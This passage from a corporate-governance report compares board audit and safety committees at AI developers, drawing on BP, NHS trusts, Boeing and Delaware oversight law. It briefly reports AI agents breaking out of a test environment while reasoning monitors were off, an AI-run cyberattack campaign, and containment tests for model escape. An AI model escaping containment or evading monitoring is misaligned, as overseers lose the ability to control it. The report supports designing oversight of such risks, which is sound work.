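That figure overstates the difference between the committees, because a chief audit executive with an urgent finding would phone the chair instead of waiting for the meeting. How often the committees actually meet is also hard to compare, since a listed company must disclose how often its audit, nominating and compensation committees met, but the same provision doesn't cover safety committees. An audit committee that holds a special meeting within two days may well act faster than a safety committee whose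 members are hard to reach. The lasting difference is in authority, because even an audit committee that acts quickly still has to persuade someone else.

Quarterly planning may be a bigger problem than quarterly reporting. Gomez and colleagues describe how the threat changed for Anthropic in 2025. In August the company reported that people using its model for cyberattacks were still closely directing the operations. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation. An audit plan written in August could have been out of date by the next quarter's meeting. A safety committee that had followed both incidents would be well placed to ask the auditors to revise the plan.

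The time an audit takes also limits the usefulness of a power to halt releases. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, about half the time between major releases. If one begins a month before a launch, its results will arrive after customers have started using the model, and a power to halt releases doesn't obviously include withdrawing a model. Auditors can partly avoid this delay by examining controls that stay in place from one model to the next, so that the committee knows about a weakness well before the next launch.

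Many serious audit findings are unrelated to a launch. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, the monitors that read their reasoning were not running, and delaying a public release would not have turned them on. For findings about internal use or the security of model weights, the useful power is the power to require changes to procedures. A board could give a safety committee that power even if it left release decisions to management.

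A safety committee that can stop a launch also affects how managers behave before it uses that power. If managers know the committee will read an audit, they have a strong reason to fix weaknesses early, but also more reason to dispute the findings or persuade the auditors to look at something else until the launch is over. Either effect could be stronger. The committee would therefore need to ask regularly whether management had tried to change the scope or timing of audits.

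The argument from the safety committee's power is stronger at some companies than at others. At Anthropic, executives make the ordinary release decisions, so the safety committee might have to persuade them just as an audit committee would. Where a safety committee has the final say, that power also creates the problem of self-review.

### Technical directors as overseers of auditors

Critics worry that technical directors would be good at discussing models but bad at supervising auditors. A machine learning professor who received the finding about the hacking tests might spend the meeting designing a better test, when the committee also needs to ask why nobody noticed the flaw for six months, who will fix it and by when. The SEC's definition of a financial expert lists "an understanding of audit committee functions" separately from knowledge of accounting, which suggests that the SEC didn't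 assume people who know accounting also understand what an audit committee does.

This gap seems easier to close, because a new director can learn in a few meetings to ask for an owner, a deadline and proof of repair, while learning to judge an evaluation takes much longer. Szerwo found that former audit partners were no better at monitoring than other financial experts, which gives this view weak support. But those other experts had a background in finance, and a career researcher might need more help.

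A committee of researchers could sensibly decide that the company should audit its tests for biological weapons risks before its content filters. But it would be less well prepared to set the chief audit executive's objectives or judge whether the internal audit team as a whole was doing good work.

### Directors who are close to the researchers

A more troubling objection is that people who understand frontier models often know the people who build them. A professor on the safety committee may have taught some of the company's researchers, may have written papers with them, or may hope that they will hire the next group of students. The professor may then find it hard to believe that a respected former student hid a bad result. These ties need not involve a fee from the company, so even a test like the one in Rule 10A-3 might not catch them.

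In the study by Wang and colleagues, the directors who improved oversight had industry experience and were also independent, so knowing an industry evidently doesn't always make directors too sympathetic to its managers. But AI safety is a much smaller field than most industries, and a formal test of independence probably misses more of the relevant relationships.

Gomez and colleagues warn that auditors who come from a company's safety team may audit controls they recently helped design, unless the company imposes a cooling-off period. Boards could apply a similar rule to directors. A former employee might join the safety committee but stay out of discussions about their old team's work for a year or two, and a professor could stay out of audits that involve close collaborators. But a committee with only three or four members can't work well if they often have to sit out.

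The safety committee's closeness to researchers can also help, because researchers may tell a director they trust about a problem they wouldn't mention to an accountant. This works only if the director then asks the auditors to investigate instead of trying to settle the problem privately.

### Advisers for the audit committee

A board could also leave safety audits with the audit committee, which could use its power under Rule 10A-3 to hire an independent evaluation specialist. The specialist could read each audit, explain what the result means and tell the committee which of management's objections are reasonable. In the hacking example, the specialist would know to ask how the model did on repeated attempts. This answers much of the argument from understanding without changing any reporting lines.

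A committee without technical knowledge may not call in an adviser if a report looks harmless to its members. An adviser who attends every discussion of safety audits would avoid this problem but might become, in effect, a director without a vote or a director's legal duties. Good candidates may also be scarce, since many specialists work for an AI developer or sell services to one.

An adviser may also lack access to the evidence. Gomez and colleagues note that when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, it relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions and didn't directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence. An adviser who works the same way can judge whether management's account makes sense, but not whether it is true. The internal auditors can check the evidence themselves, so an adviser would be more useful for interpreting their work than for replacing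 it.

### Adding experts to the audit committee

Putting AI specialists on the audit committee is the most serious alternative. The best evidence for industry expertise supports it, because Cohen and colleagues' study and the part of Wang and colleagues' study that dealt with accounts both examined expertise on audit committees. Adding specialists could also reduce overload, since Ashraf and colleagues found that extra risk duties did less damage when the committee had more directors to share them. Two additional members who understood evaluations could bring knowledge and time, and Rule 10A-3 would guarantee their independence from the company's payroll.

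But boards don't seem to recruit this way. In PwC's survey, 71% of directors said their board needed stronger AI skills. Yet only 27% rated specialised expertise as very important when choosing the next director, compared with 81% for fit with the board's culture. Among directors who wanted a colleague replaced, only 36% said their board considered skill gaps in its succession planning. AI developers surely care more about AI expertise than the average company, but they compete with one another for the few independent specialists.

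Safety specialists on an audit committee would also have to spend most of their time on matters other than safety. Even if the committee gave safety a quarter of its average meeting, the subject would get only 37 minutes every three months. A researcher who joined to work on catastrophic risk might reasonably prefer a committee that discusses little else. The other members might also leave every technical judgement to the one or two who understand it, so the committee as a whole would provide little check.

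A simpler option is to invite specialists from elsewhere on the board to audit committee meetings. In the survey by the Center for Audit Quality, 82% of respondents said that directors who aren't members may attend these meetings. Where this is allowed, those directors participate about half the time and otherwise only observe. A member of the safety committee could therefore attend whenever the audit committee discusses a safety audit, provided that the chair lets them participate.

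None of these arrangements gives the audit committee the power to delay a release. The board could add that power, but then the audit committee would have the problem of reviewing its own decisions too.

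## The case for splitting the reporting line

The best arguments for the two committees concern different powers. The audit committee has the stronger claim to control internal audit's budget and the chief audit executive's job, while the safety committee is often better able to understand safety audits and act on them. A board that accepts both arguments can divide the powers between the committees instead of choosing one. It then has to decide which audits count as safety audits and who settles disagreements. BP, the British oil company, had divided this work between two board committees before the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. Trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS) divide the oversight of clinical risk in a related way.

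### Four arrangements

Under *shared reports*, the audit committee owns the internal audit function, and the safety committee receives every safety audit in full at the same time as the audit committee. The safety committee can request an engagement and question the auditors, but it can't order or block an audit.

A *joint plan* also keeps one internal audit function under one chief audit executive, but the audit plan takes effect only when both committees approve it. If they can't agree, the full board decides. The audit committee sets the total budget, including a minimum for safety audits that it can't reduce without the safety committee's consent.

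A *separate safety team* has its own head, charter and budget, and reports only to the safety committee. Internal audit still reports to the audit committee and covers everything else.

Under the *one recipient* arrangement, either a combined audit and safety committee or the full board holds all the powers and receives all the audits.

The two committees can share a single functional reporting line only if they receive the same reports and agree on a joint audit plan. A company can avoid sharing the line by setting up a separate safety audit team, so that each committee has its own auditors, or by combining the directors into one committee that receives all the reports.

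| Power | Shared reports | Joint plan | Separate safety team | One recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Audit committee | Audit committee; safety committee must agree to changes in the safety scope | Each committee, for its own team | Combined committee or full board |
| Audit plan | Audit committee, after hearing the safety committee's requests | Both committees | Each committee, for its own team | Combined committee or full board |
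| Budget | Audit committee | Audit committee, with a protected minimum for safety audits | Each committee, for its own team | Combined committee or full board |
| Appointment and removal | Audit committee | Audit committee appoints; both must agree to a removal | Each committee, for its own team's head | Combined committee or full board |
| Pay | Audit committee gives its views | Both committees give their views | Each committee gives its views on its own team's head | Combined committee or full board gives its views |
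| Receipt of results | Audit committee receives everything; safety committee receives safety audits | Same as under shared reports | Safety committee receives safety audits; audit committee receives the rest | Combined committee or full board |
| Private meetings | Both committees | Both committees | Each committee, with its own team's head | Combined committee or full board |
| Follow-up | Audit committee, with the safety committee's opinion on safety repairs | Safety committee for safety findings; audit committee for the rest | Each committee, for its own team's findings | Combined committee or full board |

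A joint plan best addresses the concern that directors without technical knowledge won't know which safety engagements to choose. A separate team could hire machine learning specialists on its own terms, but if the safety committee takes part in release decisions, it would control the jobs of the people who audit those decisions. Sending reports to only one committee prevents disputes over which should receive them, but it excludes the other committee, whose members could have judged the response from outside.

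The listing rules limit some of these choices. A company listed on the New York Stock Exchange could create a combined committee only by widening the audit committee's remit, and every member would have to pass the legal test of independence. If the company had a separate safety team, its internal auditors would still have to give the audit committee their own assessments of risk management. OpenAI probably couldn't create a combined committee without renegotiating its agreements with the two attorneys general, because those agreements place its two committees in different legal entities.

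### Three cases at the border of safety

Most engagements are easy to classify, such as an audit of expense claims (not safety) or of tests for biological weapons capability (safety). Audits of the security of model weights, a misleading public claim about safety or a budget cut to the evaluation team are harder to classify.

Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the company would lose one of its most valuable assets. Gomez and colleagues point out that model-level controls, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, don't protect against theft. Most companies assign cybersecurity to the audit committee, but BP includes security, cyber security and data risks in its safety committee's remit.

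Suppose one login system protects both the weights and the payroll, and auditors find that former contractors can still use it. Under shared reports, both committees read the finding, so its label hardly matters. Under a joint plan, they only have to agree which of them follows up. With a separate safety team, either both teams test the same system or one relies on the other's work. The safety team should probably lead on anything that protects the weights, since much of the harm from a theft could fall on people outside the company. It should still send the finding to internal audit, which is responsible for auditing the payroll.

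A misleading claim can be harder to assign to one committee because the safeguards may all have worked. Suppose a developer says on its website that it tests every model for biological weapons capability before anyone uses it. Auditors find that employees used two models for several weeks before the tests. If the safety framework covers only models released to customers, nobody has broken it, but the claim is still false.

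Gomez and colleagues include the integrity of external disclosures among the subjects of governance-level audits, so safety auditors could reasonably examine the claim, but correcting it is closer to the audit committee's usual work. BP's annual report for 2025 describes an audit committee that monitors the integrity of financial reporting, including environmental and social disclosures, and coordinates input from other committees as needed. An AI developer's audit committee could similarly make sure the company corrects the claim, while its safety committee considers whether employees should have waited for the tests. If a separate safety team reported only to the safety committee, the audit committee might never learn that the claim was false.

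The budget cut is the hardest of these cases to catch. Suppose the chief financial officer reduces the evaluation team from 20 people to 14. The team still completes every required test, but it spends six days on each model instead of ten and no longer repeats tests with odd results. An auditor who only checks whether staff completed the tests will find nothing wrong.

Neither committee would normally approve the evaluation team's budget, and if management cut it, the audit committee would probably hear about the saving first. BP's audit committee, for example, monitored progress in 2025 towards a target of $4–5 billion in structural cost reductions. There is no sign that these savings weakened BP's safety work, but a committee that tracks cost reductions could easily see a smaller evaluation team as progress. The safety committee might not hear of the cut until the quality of the tests had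 fallen.

The cut is management's decision, but a safety audit can properly cover its effect on the tests. The company could require its finance team to tell the safety committee and the chief audit executive about any cut of, say, more than 10% to a team that runs a control in the safety framework. If the developer has signed the EU Code of Practice, the cut could also be a compliance matter, because Commitment 8 covers the resources of people responsible for managing systemic risk.

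Of the three arrangements, the definition of safety matters most with a separate team, because it determines who does the audit as well as who reads it. When reports are shared, misclassifying an issue does little harm if the chief audit executive sends doubtful cases to both committees.

### Two masters, duplicated requests and the budget

The most common objection to split reporting is that the two committees can make conflicting demands on the chief audit executive. The audit committee might want the revenue system checked by year-end, while the safety committee wants the same specialists to examine a new model's safeguards. Whichever committee has more influence over the executive's career will probably get its audit first.

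This objection is weak against shared reports, because only the audit committee gives instructions. BP has a similar arrangement for its head of ethics and compliance. One board committee approves that person's appointment and termination, while the safety committee receives the person's briefings on emerging risks and can use them without controlling the person's job.

The objection is more serious for a joint plan. The full board can settle disputes, but this takes time and disputes could be frequent. Gomez and colleagues note that IIA guidance recommends reviewing the risk assessment behind the audit plan at least quarterly in fast-changing environments, so two committees might have to approve changes four times a year. They could let their chairs approve urgent changes between meetings and have the other members review them later.

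Members who sit on both committees can also help them avoid conflicting requests. National Grid, a British energy network company, says in its *Audit Committee Terms of Reference* that the audit committee should normally include at least one member of its safety, environment and health committee. The shared member can explain why one committee's request matters before the other rejects it. But this member should stay out of the discussion when the audit committee judges a decision they helped make on the safety committee.

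Critics also worry about duplicated requests. A head of evaluations might have to explain the same test to internal audit in March, to a separate safety team in April and to outside assessors in May. Gomez and colleagues warn that more frequent audits mean more interviews, document requests and walkthroughs, which take staff away from safety and engineering work. This could make safety worse if the people answering the questions are the ones who should be fixing the problems.

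Shared reports and joint plans add few requests because one team still does the auditing. Two teams could keep a common list of requests and reuse each other's evidence, but each would have to check that the other's work was reliable. They would also need to agree on who owned a finding both had worked on. Gomez and colleagues see similar risks of duplication and fragmented accountability when internal auditors work with outside specialists.

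The budget objection is that neither committee may feel responsible for the total. Suppose internal audit has 1,000 days a year, of which 280 are for safety audits. If the audit committee cuts the total to 800 and spreads the cut proportionally, safety audits fall to 224 days. If the 280 days are protected, all other audits fall from 720 days to 520, a cut of 28% instead of 20%. The audit committee could fairly complain that its other audits had borne the whole cut, and the safety committee would have no reason to economise.

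A protected minimum still seems better than an open-ended claim on the budget, because the safety committee would have to persuade the audit committee or the full board to get more days. The board should review the minimum each year. A company whose models have become much more capable may need more than 280 days, and one that has ended a risky line of research may need fewer.

### What the Baker panel found at BP

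On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then formed an outside panel under James Baker to examine safety oversight at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety, such as preventing falls, from process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and dangerous releases. BP had mistakenly taken its improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. Directors of an AI company could make the same mistake by taking a drop in everyday harmful outputs as evidence that the model weights were secure.

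BP's refining business ran the process safety audits that the panel criticised, so they were not internal audits in the technical sense. The auditors were mostly employees from other sites, and BP gave them no formal training. An audit typically lasted one working week. The auditors mainly checked whether the required systems were in place, and BP doesn't appear to have used the audits to find out whether those systems worked well. The reports went to the refinery's manager and safety staff, who decided how to respond. Little, if any, of this information reached BP's executives.

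Auditors therefore kept finding the same problems. At the Toledo refinery, 44 pressure safety valves were overdue for testing in 2001 and 54 in 2004. At Cherry Point, staff had closed a finding about untested fire water systems "with intent of compliance—not actual compliance", in the words of the next audit team. In mid-2005, BP's refining business had 2,378 open action items, and almost a third were past their target dates.

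BP also had a proper internal audit function, which noticed the pattern. According to the Baker panel, internal audit reviewed the results of the 2003 and 2004 safety audits across BP's businesses and criticised how managers tracked and completed repairs. In August 2005 it reported that "no one is apparently concerned as to whether subsequent actions are completed". BP's review of the 2005 audits raised the same concern.

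BP's board already had a committee that oversaw safety, the Environment and Ethics Assurance Committee. It received an annual report on health, safety, security and the environment, but managers combined the data at each level as it moved up, so the report didn't show figures for individual refineries. The report for 2002 included a promise to monitor overdue inspections and leaks, but later reports didn't cover performance on either. The committee did hear about some problems in general terms. For example, the report for 2004 noted that people widely tolerated breaches of basic safety rules and that this hadn't materially improved.

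The panel concluded that the board had not ensured, as a matter of best practice, that management had an effective process safety system. It based this on reports to the committee, parts of the committee's minutes and interviews with managers, but did not speak to the board. It recommended an independent monitor who would report to the board every year for at least five years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the explosion, called on BP to add a director with expertise in process safety.

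The panel suggested that BP's board consider seven principles adapted from British work on health and safety governance. One would have the audit committee review the process for controlling safety risks, and another would allow a separate safety committee, so both committees could have a role. The panel didn't recommend a particular committee for safety audits.

BP's experience is good evidence that a safety committee isn't enough if managers summarise everything it reads. Shared reports would have made BP's committee more likely to notice the overdue valves, but only if real internal auditors had examined the valves and sent the committee their full results. The panel also found that head office had overloaded refinery staff with safety and other initiatives, which may have undermined process safety. This supports the objection about duplicated requests, since BP had plenty of audits and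 reviews but often failed to act on them.

After the explosion, BP created a new group of safety auditors outside the refining business. The auditors would spend ten days at each site, and about half of them would come from outside the company. BP's internal audit function would review the group's work once a year. The group resembled a separate safety team but belonged to management. An AI developer could use a similar structure, with a specialist team in the second line testing the safeguards and internal auditors checking those tests on the directors' behalf.

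### Deepwater Horizon as a test

By 2009, two board committees at BP worked with the head of internal audit, called the general auditor. According to BP's annual report for that year, the audit committee monitored the effectiveness of internal audit, received its findings every quarter and met the general auditor without executives present. The safety, ethics and environment assurance committee also dealt regularly with the general auditor. At the start of each year, the two committees met together to review the general auditor's report on controls and risk management.

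The joint meeting in January 2010 covered the company's significant risks, the results of the past year's audits and management's response to serious weaknesses. The chairman of the board attended, and on February 26 he signed a statement that the board had enough information to review the company's internal controls. The board was also satisfied that management had taken, or was taking, appropriate action on any significant failings.

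Fifty-three days later, on April 20, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while working on a BP well. Eleven workers died, and the well caused the largest marine oil spill in American history.

The disaster is strong evidence that an annual joint meeting does not guarantee effective oversight, but much weaker evidence against dividing the work between committees. At that meeting, members of both committees heard the same reports, much as a combined committee would have. If the danger was missing from the reports, a different reporting line would not have helped unless it also changed what the auditors examined.

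BP's description of the meeting doesn't show whether internal auditors had examined the controls on its deepwater wells. The Baker panel's recommendations were for refineries, so BP could have followed them without improving its drilling. If the auditors had reported a relevant weakness and neither committee had pursued it, that would count against the arrangement. If the auditors had never looked at drilling, the audit plan would be more at fault, and a joint plan might have helped if the safety committee had asked for an audit of it.

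BP's directors had already seen a possible weakness in how the committees worked together. In January 2010, the board discussed an outside evaluation that pointed to heavy workloads and expected turnover on the committees. The board planned to look for ways to ensure an appropriate overlap in membership between related committees, and it encouraged directors to observe meetings of committees they didn't belong to.

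### BP's current arrangement

BP now uses something close to shared reports. In 2025, according to BP, the audit committee approved the internal audit plan, judged whether the function had enough resources and met its head privately. It also challenged management's progress in closing audit findings. The safety and sustainability committee received regular updates on internal audit's work, with a focus on operational safety audits, and an annual report on internal controls. BP says this gives the committee an independent view of management's safety performance.

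BP's safety committee is in a weaker position than it would be under shared reports as defined above. It received "updates", which may have been summaries, and summaries were part of the problem before Texas City. The head of internal audit regularly attended the audit committee's meetings but isn't listed as a regular attendee of the safety committee's, and BP mentions no private meeting between the head of internal audit and the safety committee. No director sat on both committees during the year, although the committees received combined updates on safety at joint ventures that BP doesn't operate.

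BP's safety results don't show whether the arrangement works. BP counted 27 process safety events in its two most serious categories in 2025, 29% fewer than in 2024, but its figures imply that events in the more serious category rose from three to five. The Baker panel had warned against judging process safety by year-to-year changes in the number of incidents, because serious accidents are rare. Four workers died in BP's retail and roadside assistance businesses in 2025, but those deaths had little to do with process safety.

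### Quality committees in the English NHS

NHS trusts run most hospitals in England. Their boards commonly have an audit committee and a quality committee, which oversees patient safety and the standard of care. The *NHS Audit Committee Handbook*, from the Healthcare Financial Management Association, a professional body for NHS finance staff, includes model terms of reference. Under these terms, the audit committee reviews governance, risk management and internal control across all of a trust's activities, both clinical and financial. It also approves the plan for internal audit and considers its main findings.

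The audit committee and the quality committee have separate jobs. The quality committee might ask why infections have risen on a surgical ward and whether the doctors' response is adequate. The audit committee asks whether the quality committee has reliable evidence and whether the trust's system for managing clinical risk works. Under the model terms, the audit committee reviews the quality committee's work and considers how much assurance it can take from clinical audit.

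In a clinical audit, doctors and nurses compare the care patients received with an agreed standard, often to improve their own service. The nearest equivalent at an AI company would be a safety team's review of its own evaluations. Internal auditors have a different role, and could then examine whether the team chose sensible subjects to review, reported bad results and acted on them.

The NHS model offers a useful way to address the problem of self-review. An AI company's safety committee could judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate, while its audit committee judged whether the safety committee was getting honest and complete information. The audit committee would need some technical help, but it wouldn't have to repeat the safety committee's work. The model's weakness is that audit committee directors may accept the quality committee's assurances without checking them, especially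 when the subject is unfamiliar. We found no review of how well this division has worked in practice, so the NHS provides a precedent for the design but doesn't show that it makes patients safer.

### What differs at AI companies

BP's auditors can count valves that are overdue for testing, and NHS auditors can compare a hospital's care with national clinical guidelines. AI developers mostly write their own safety frameworks, and a safety committee may approve the framework that auditors then use as their standard. If the framework requires too little, an audit can show full compliance without showing that the model is safe. Someone outside the safety committee should therefore be able to request an audit of the framework itself. The audit committee could do this under either shared reports or a joint plan.

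AI models also change much faster than refineries. After Texas City, BP planned to audit each large site every three years. Gomez and colleagues give an interval of roughly 110 days between major releases, at which AI developers would make about ten in three years. If the two committees met jointly once a year, about three releases would occur between meetings, so they would need a way to exchange urgent findings in the meantime.

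BP is a closer precedent for Anthropic than for OpenAI. BP's board left management to the chief executive, and its safety committee mainly monitored the results, whereas OpenAI's committee can halt releases.

In 2025 BP also had enough non-executive directors to fill both committees without overlap. Anthropic's board is probably too small for that. OpenAI has more directors, but even sharing reports with both committees would require the commercial company's internal auditors to send confidential findings to a foundation committee. The foundation would need a clear contractual right to receive them in full.

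## How safety findings fall between committees

Two board committees can both know about a safety problem and still not get it fixed. In 2022, managers at Boeing, the American aircraft manufacturer, told both the safety committee and the audit committee that factory workers were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and described their plans to stop it. In 2023, the managers reported no meaningful improvement. Besides informing both committees, a board has to decide which directors must make sure a problem is fixed, and by when.

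### Blue Bell and the duty to try

Boeing, Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are all Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. Under that law, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Lawyers call these suits Caremark claims, after a 1996 case. Directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to set up a reporting system or by knowingly ignoring warnings.

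The leading case on safety is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court's decision on Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream. Blue Bell had five positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2013 and ten in 2014. According to the shareholder's complaint, managers knew about the contamination but never told the board. In September 2014, the directors heard that an outside sanitation audit "went well". In 2015 an outbreak killed three people, and Blue Bell recalled all its products.

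A lower court had dismissed the claim because it thought the shareholder was really complaining that Blue Bell's controls hadn't worked well. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, inferring from the complaint that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for the subject at its meetings and no protocol for managers to pass on important safety reports. The defendants argued that government inspections made board-level monitoring unnecessary. The court replied that a company can comply with regulations without its board monitoring safety at all, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains.

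The legal test is whether directors made a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system of monitoring at board level. The American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* quotes the passage in which the court summed this up in one word, "try". Directors have wide discretion over the system's design. The court treated the three gaps at Blue Bell as evidence that its board had not tried, but did not turn them into a checklist. An AI developer's board can pass this test without a safety committee or internal auditors.

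### Boeing's audit committee before the crashes

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued, and in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed their case against the directors to continue. Boeing's audit committee was responsible for overseeing risk, but its charter didn't mention safety and it dealt mainly with financial risks. No other committee was responsible for airplane safety. The full board didn't discuss safety regularly, and managers chose when to raise it and mostly reported favourable news.

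Zurn applied *Marchand* and treated airplane safety as critical to Boeing's business. The board therefore needed its own way to monitor safety, and Boeing's dealings with its regulator didn't meet that requirement. Zurn also accepted, for the purposes of that ruling, that the directors had ignored a red flag when they treated the first crash as a public relations problem instead of asking whether the aircraft was safe. These conclusions rested on the shareholders' allegations, and the case never went to trial.

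Boeing received $237.5 million in the settlement that followed. At the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022), the shareholders' lawyer Joel Friedlander said they had sought the money from the directors' insurers, whose policies covered up to $550 million. He also said it would have been very difficult to prove bad faith in the period before the first crash. The stronger claim was that directors should have acted between the two crashes. So even in a case famous for the lack of a safety committee, the lawyers who brought it doubted that this alone would have made any director liable.

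### The Aerospace Safety Committee and the door plug

The governance reforms that came with the settlement filled the gap in the old charter. An independent Aerospace Safety Committee would oversee the safety of Boeing's products, including how the company made them. At least three directors had to have knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety. A new safety organisation inside the company would report to the chief engineer and the committee.

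*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes how Boeing's board divided oversight between its safety and audit committees. The safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, about once every six weeks. It received a register of safety risks, and managers aimed to tell it or the full board about serious incidents within 24 hours. The audit committee oversaw internal controls and legal compliance, including with aviation regulations.

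The false certifications concerned both committees. A Boeing worker "stamps" a manufacturing step to certify that it is complete and meets the requirements, so a wrong stamp makes the aircraft's records unreliable. The safety committee's register listed this as a moderate risk. The audit committee read about it in an annual compliance report, under the high-priority category "Production & Quality". Managers had analysed the causes, introduced new training and simplified the instructions, but the problem had remained "steady" since 2021, according to the 2023 compliance report.

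On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to reach defective rivets and had not put the bolts back. They did not record the removal, and nobody inspected the plug after they closed it. The safety committee met within a day, and some of its members planned to join an inspection of the factory. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later reported 97 alleged instances of noncompliance.

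The stamping problem resembles this failure, but solving it might not have prevented the accident. A false stamp records work that nobody did properly, whereas the workers who removed the bolts recorded nothing. The directors may have received a more relevant warning in a form they couldn't use. According to a later plea agreement, the FAA had taken numerous actions since 2019 over Boeing's policy on removals. The compliance reports mentioned letters and notices from the FAA, but the shareholders didn't show that the directors knew what these were about.

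The accident shows that a company can have serious manufacturing failures even when its board has an expert safety committee that meets often. The committee may still have prevented other accidents, but nobody can know how many Boeing would have had without it.

### What the 2026 dismissal means for directors

Shareholders sued again, and Zurn dismissed their claims in August 2026. Their 95 pages of allegations drew on reports to the board and its committees. Zurn described the relevant warnings as "yellow flags" about general risks, many of which managers were already working on. In Zurn's view, none made the need for directors to act so clear that ignoring the warning would imply bad faith. Delaware's courts also don't find bad faith merely because an attempt to fix a problem came late or failed. A post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance concludes that courts may not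 second-guess oversight judgments that directors made in good faith.

The decision is therefore poor evidence that Boeing's committees did their work well. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon still advise directors to consider reviewing whether their monitoring and reporting give them meaningful oversight (*Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, 2026).

Zurn also distinguished business risk from legal compliance. Directors have wide discretion over how much business risk to take, but they may not knowingly let the company break the law. For an AI developer, skipping a safety test could raise either issue. If only an internal policy required the test, skipping it would probably be a business risk, but if a large developer promised the test in the safety framework it publishes under California's law, skipping it could be a violation. A committee that hears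 only that "some testing was incomplete" can't tell whether the company may have broken the law.

Neither *Marchand* nor the Boeing decisions require a board to name an owner for each finding, set a deadline for fixing it or send it to a particular committee. A board could meet its legal duty even if a finding went unaddressed for a year because neither committee took responsibility for it.

### How a finding loses its owner

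The easiest cause to see is the wording of committee charters. Before the crashes, Boeing's audit committee was responsible for "risk", but nobody had decided whether that included an unsafe aircraft. An AI company's audit committee could be just as unsure whether "risk" includes a model that escapes its test environment. Adding "safety" to a charter closes this gap but can create an overlap. After Boeing's reforms, false stamps fell under both the safety committee's responsibility for manufacturing and the audit committee's responsibility for compliance. A board can check its charters by taking the company's five worst incidents of the past year and asking each committee chair separately which committee was responsible for each one.

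When the two committees' responsibilities overlap, each may see only half of a problem and close the finding believing that it has done its job. Suppose an engineer records a safety test as passed without running it. The safety committee may treat this as a technical question about whether the model is safe, and get the test run but leave the engineer's other records unchecked. The audit committee may treat it as a compliance question about whether staff followed the procedure, and get the procedure corrected but leave the missing test unrun.

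A finding can also become less alarming on its way to the board. BP's managers combined safety data until directors could no longer see the results for individual refineries, and Blue Bell's directors heard about a good audit but not about the listeria. If auditors test 160 controls and two fail, a manager can truthfully report that 99% of controls work. But if both failures are missing containment tests, the 99% figure hides the only result directors urgently need. Longer reports don't necessarily help, since Boeing's directors already received a great deal of accurate information.

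Each committee may also believe that the other is acting. The Australian banking regulator's inquiry found a similar lack of ownership among executives at Commonwealth Bank, one of the country's largest banks. *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) reported shortcomings in governance and accountability, particularly for non-financial risks. According to the summary in Rask Media's *APRA* (2018), key risks had no owner on the executive committee, the bank was weak at escalating problems, and the board and its committees did not challenge emerging risks enough.

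Boards set up committees partly to keep directors from leaving work to one another. *Systematic Review on the Effects of Multi-Committee Directors on the Monitoring Effectiveness* (Behrmann, Ceschinski et al., 2017) notes that committees make each member more accountable and discourage this free-riding. But it can return between committees. Suppose a chair who is solely responsible for a finding has an 80% chance of acting on it in time. If two chairs receive it and each has only a 50% chance of acting, because each half expects the other to, the chance that at least one acts is 75% (1 − 0.5²) if they decide independently, slightly worse than with one chair. Two chairs do better than one only if each has more than about a 55% chance of acting. If both rely on the same reassuring summary, their decisions aren't independent and the chance that at least one acts is even lower.

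AI developers have good reasons to limit who can read about an unpatched weakness or a test for biological weapons capability. But this secrecy makes an audit committee that knows a restricted report exists more likely to assume, reasonably, that the people allowed to read it are dealing with the problem. OpenAI's Audit & Risk committee, for example, might assume this about Transluce's unredacted findings, which are due to go to the safety committee. A company can usually hide the dangerous technical details and still tell both committees how serious the weakness is, who must fix it and by when.

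### An invented example: two missing containment tests

In this invented example, an AI company's published safety framework requires a containment test before each internal deployment, which means before employees or automated agents start using a model inside the company. The test checks whether the model can escape its isolated environment.

On March 1, 2027, internal auditors finish checking all eight internal deployments of the past year. Every record shows a pass, but two have no test log. The engineers responsible admit that they copied the results from an earlier model. The models in these two deployments are still in use, and one is due for public release on March 22. The safety committee next meets on April 13 and the audit committee on May 11. Each meets every 90 days.

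Management accepts the finding. The head of infrastructure takes ownership of it and promises to fix it by April 30. On paper, the chief audit executive has no serious dispute or accepted risk to escalate. On April 30, the head of infrastructure introduces a form that requires staff to attach a log, and marks the finding as fixed. Unless a director intervenes, nobody runs the two missing tests.

| Date | Audit committee alone | Safety committee alone | Both, through shared reports |
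|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | The report waits for the May papers | The report waits for the April papers | Both chairs receive the full report |
| March 22 | The release goes ahead | The release goes ahead | The release goes ahead |
| April 13 | The safety committee meets without hearing of the finding | The committee asks for the missing tests, and staff run them by April 16 | The safety committee sees an owner and a due date, and leaves follow-up to the audit committee |
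| May 11 | The committee reads "deployment records incomplete, repaired April 30" and moves on | The audit committee meets without hearing about the false records | The audit committee sees that the safety committee discussed the finding in April, and closes it |
| Result | A better form, but no tests | Both tests, 46 days after the finding, but no check for other false records | A better form, but no tests |

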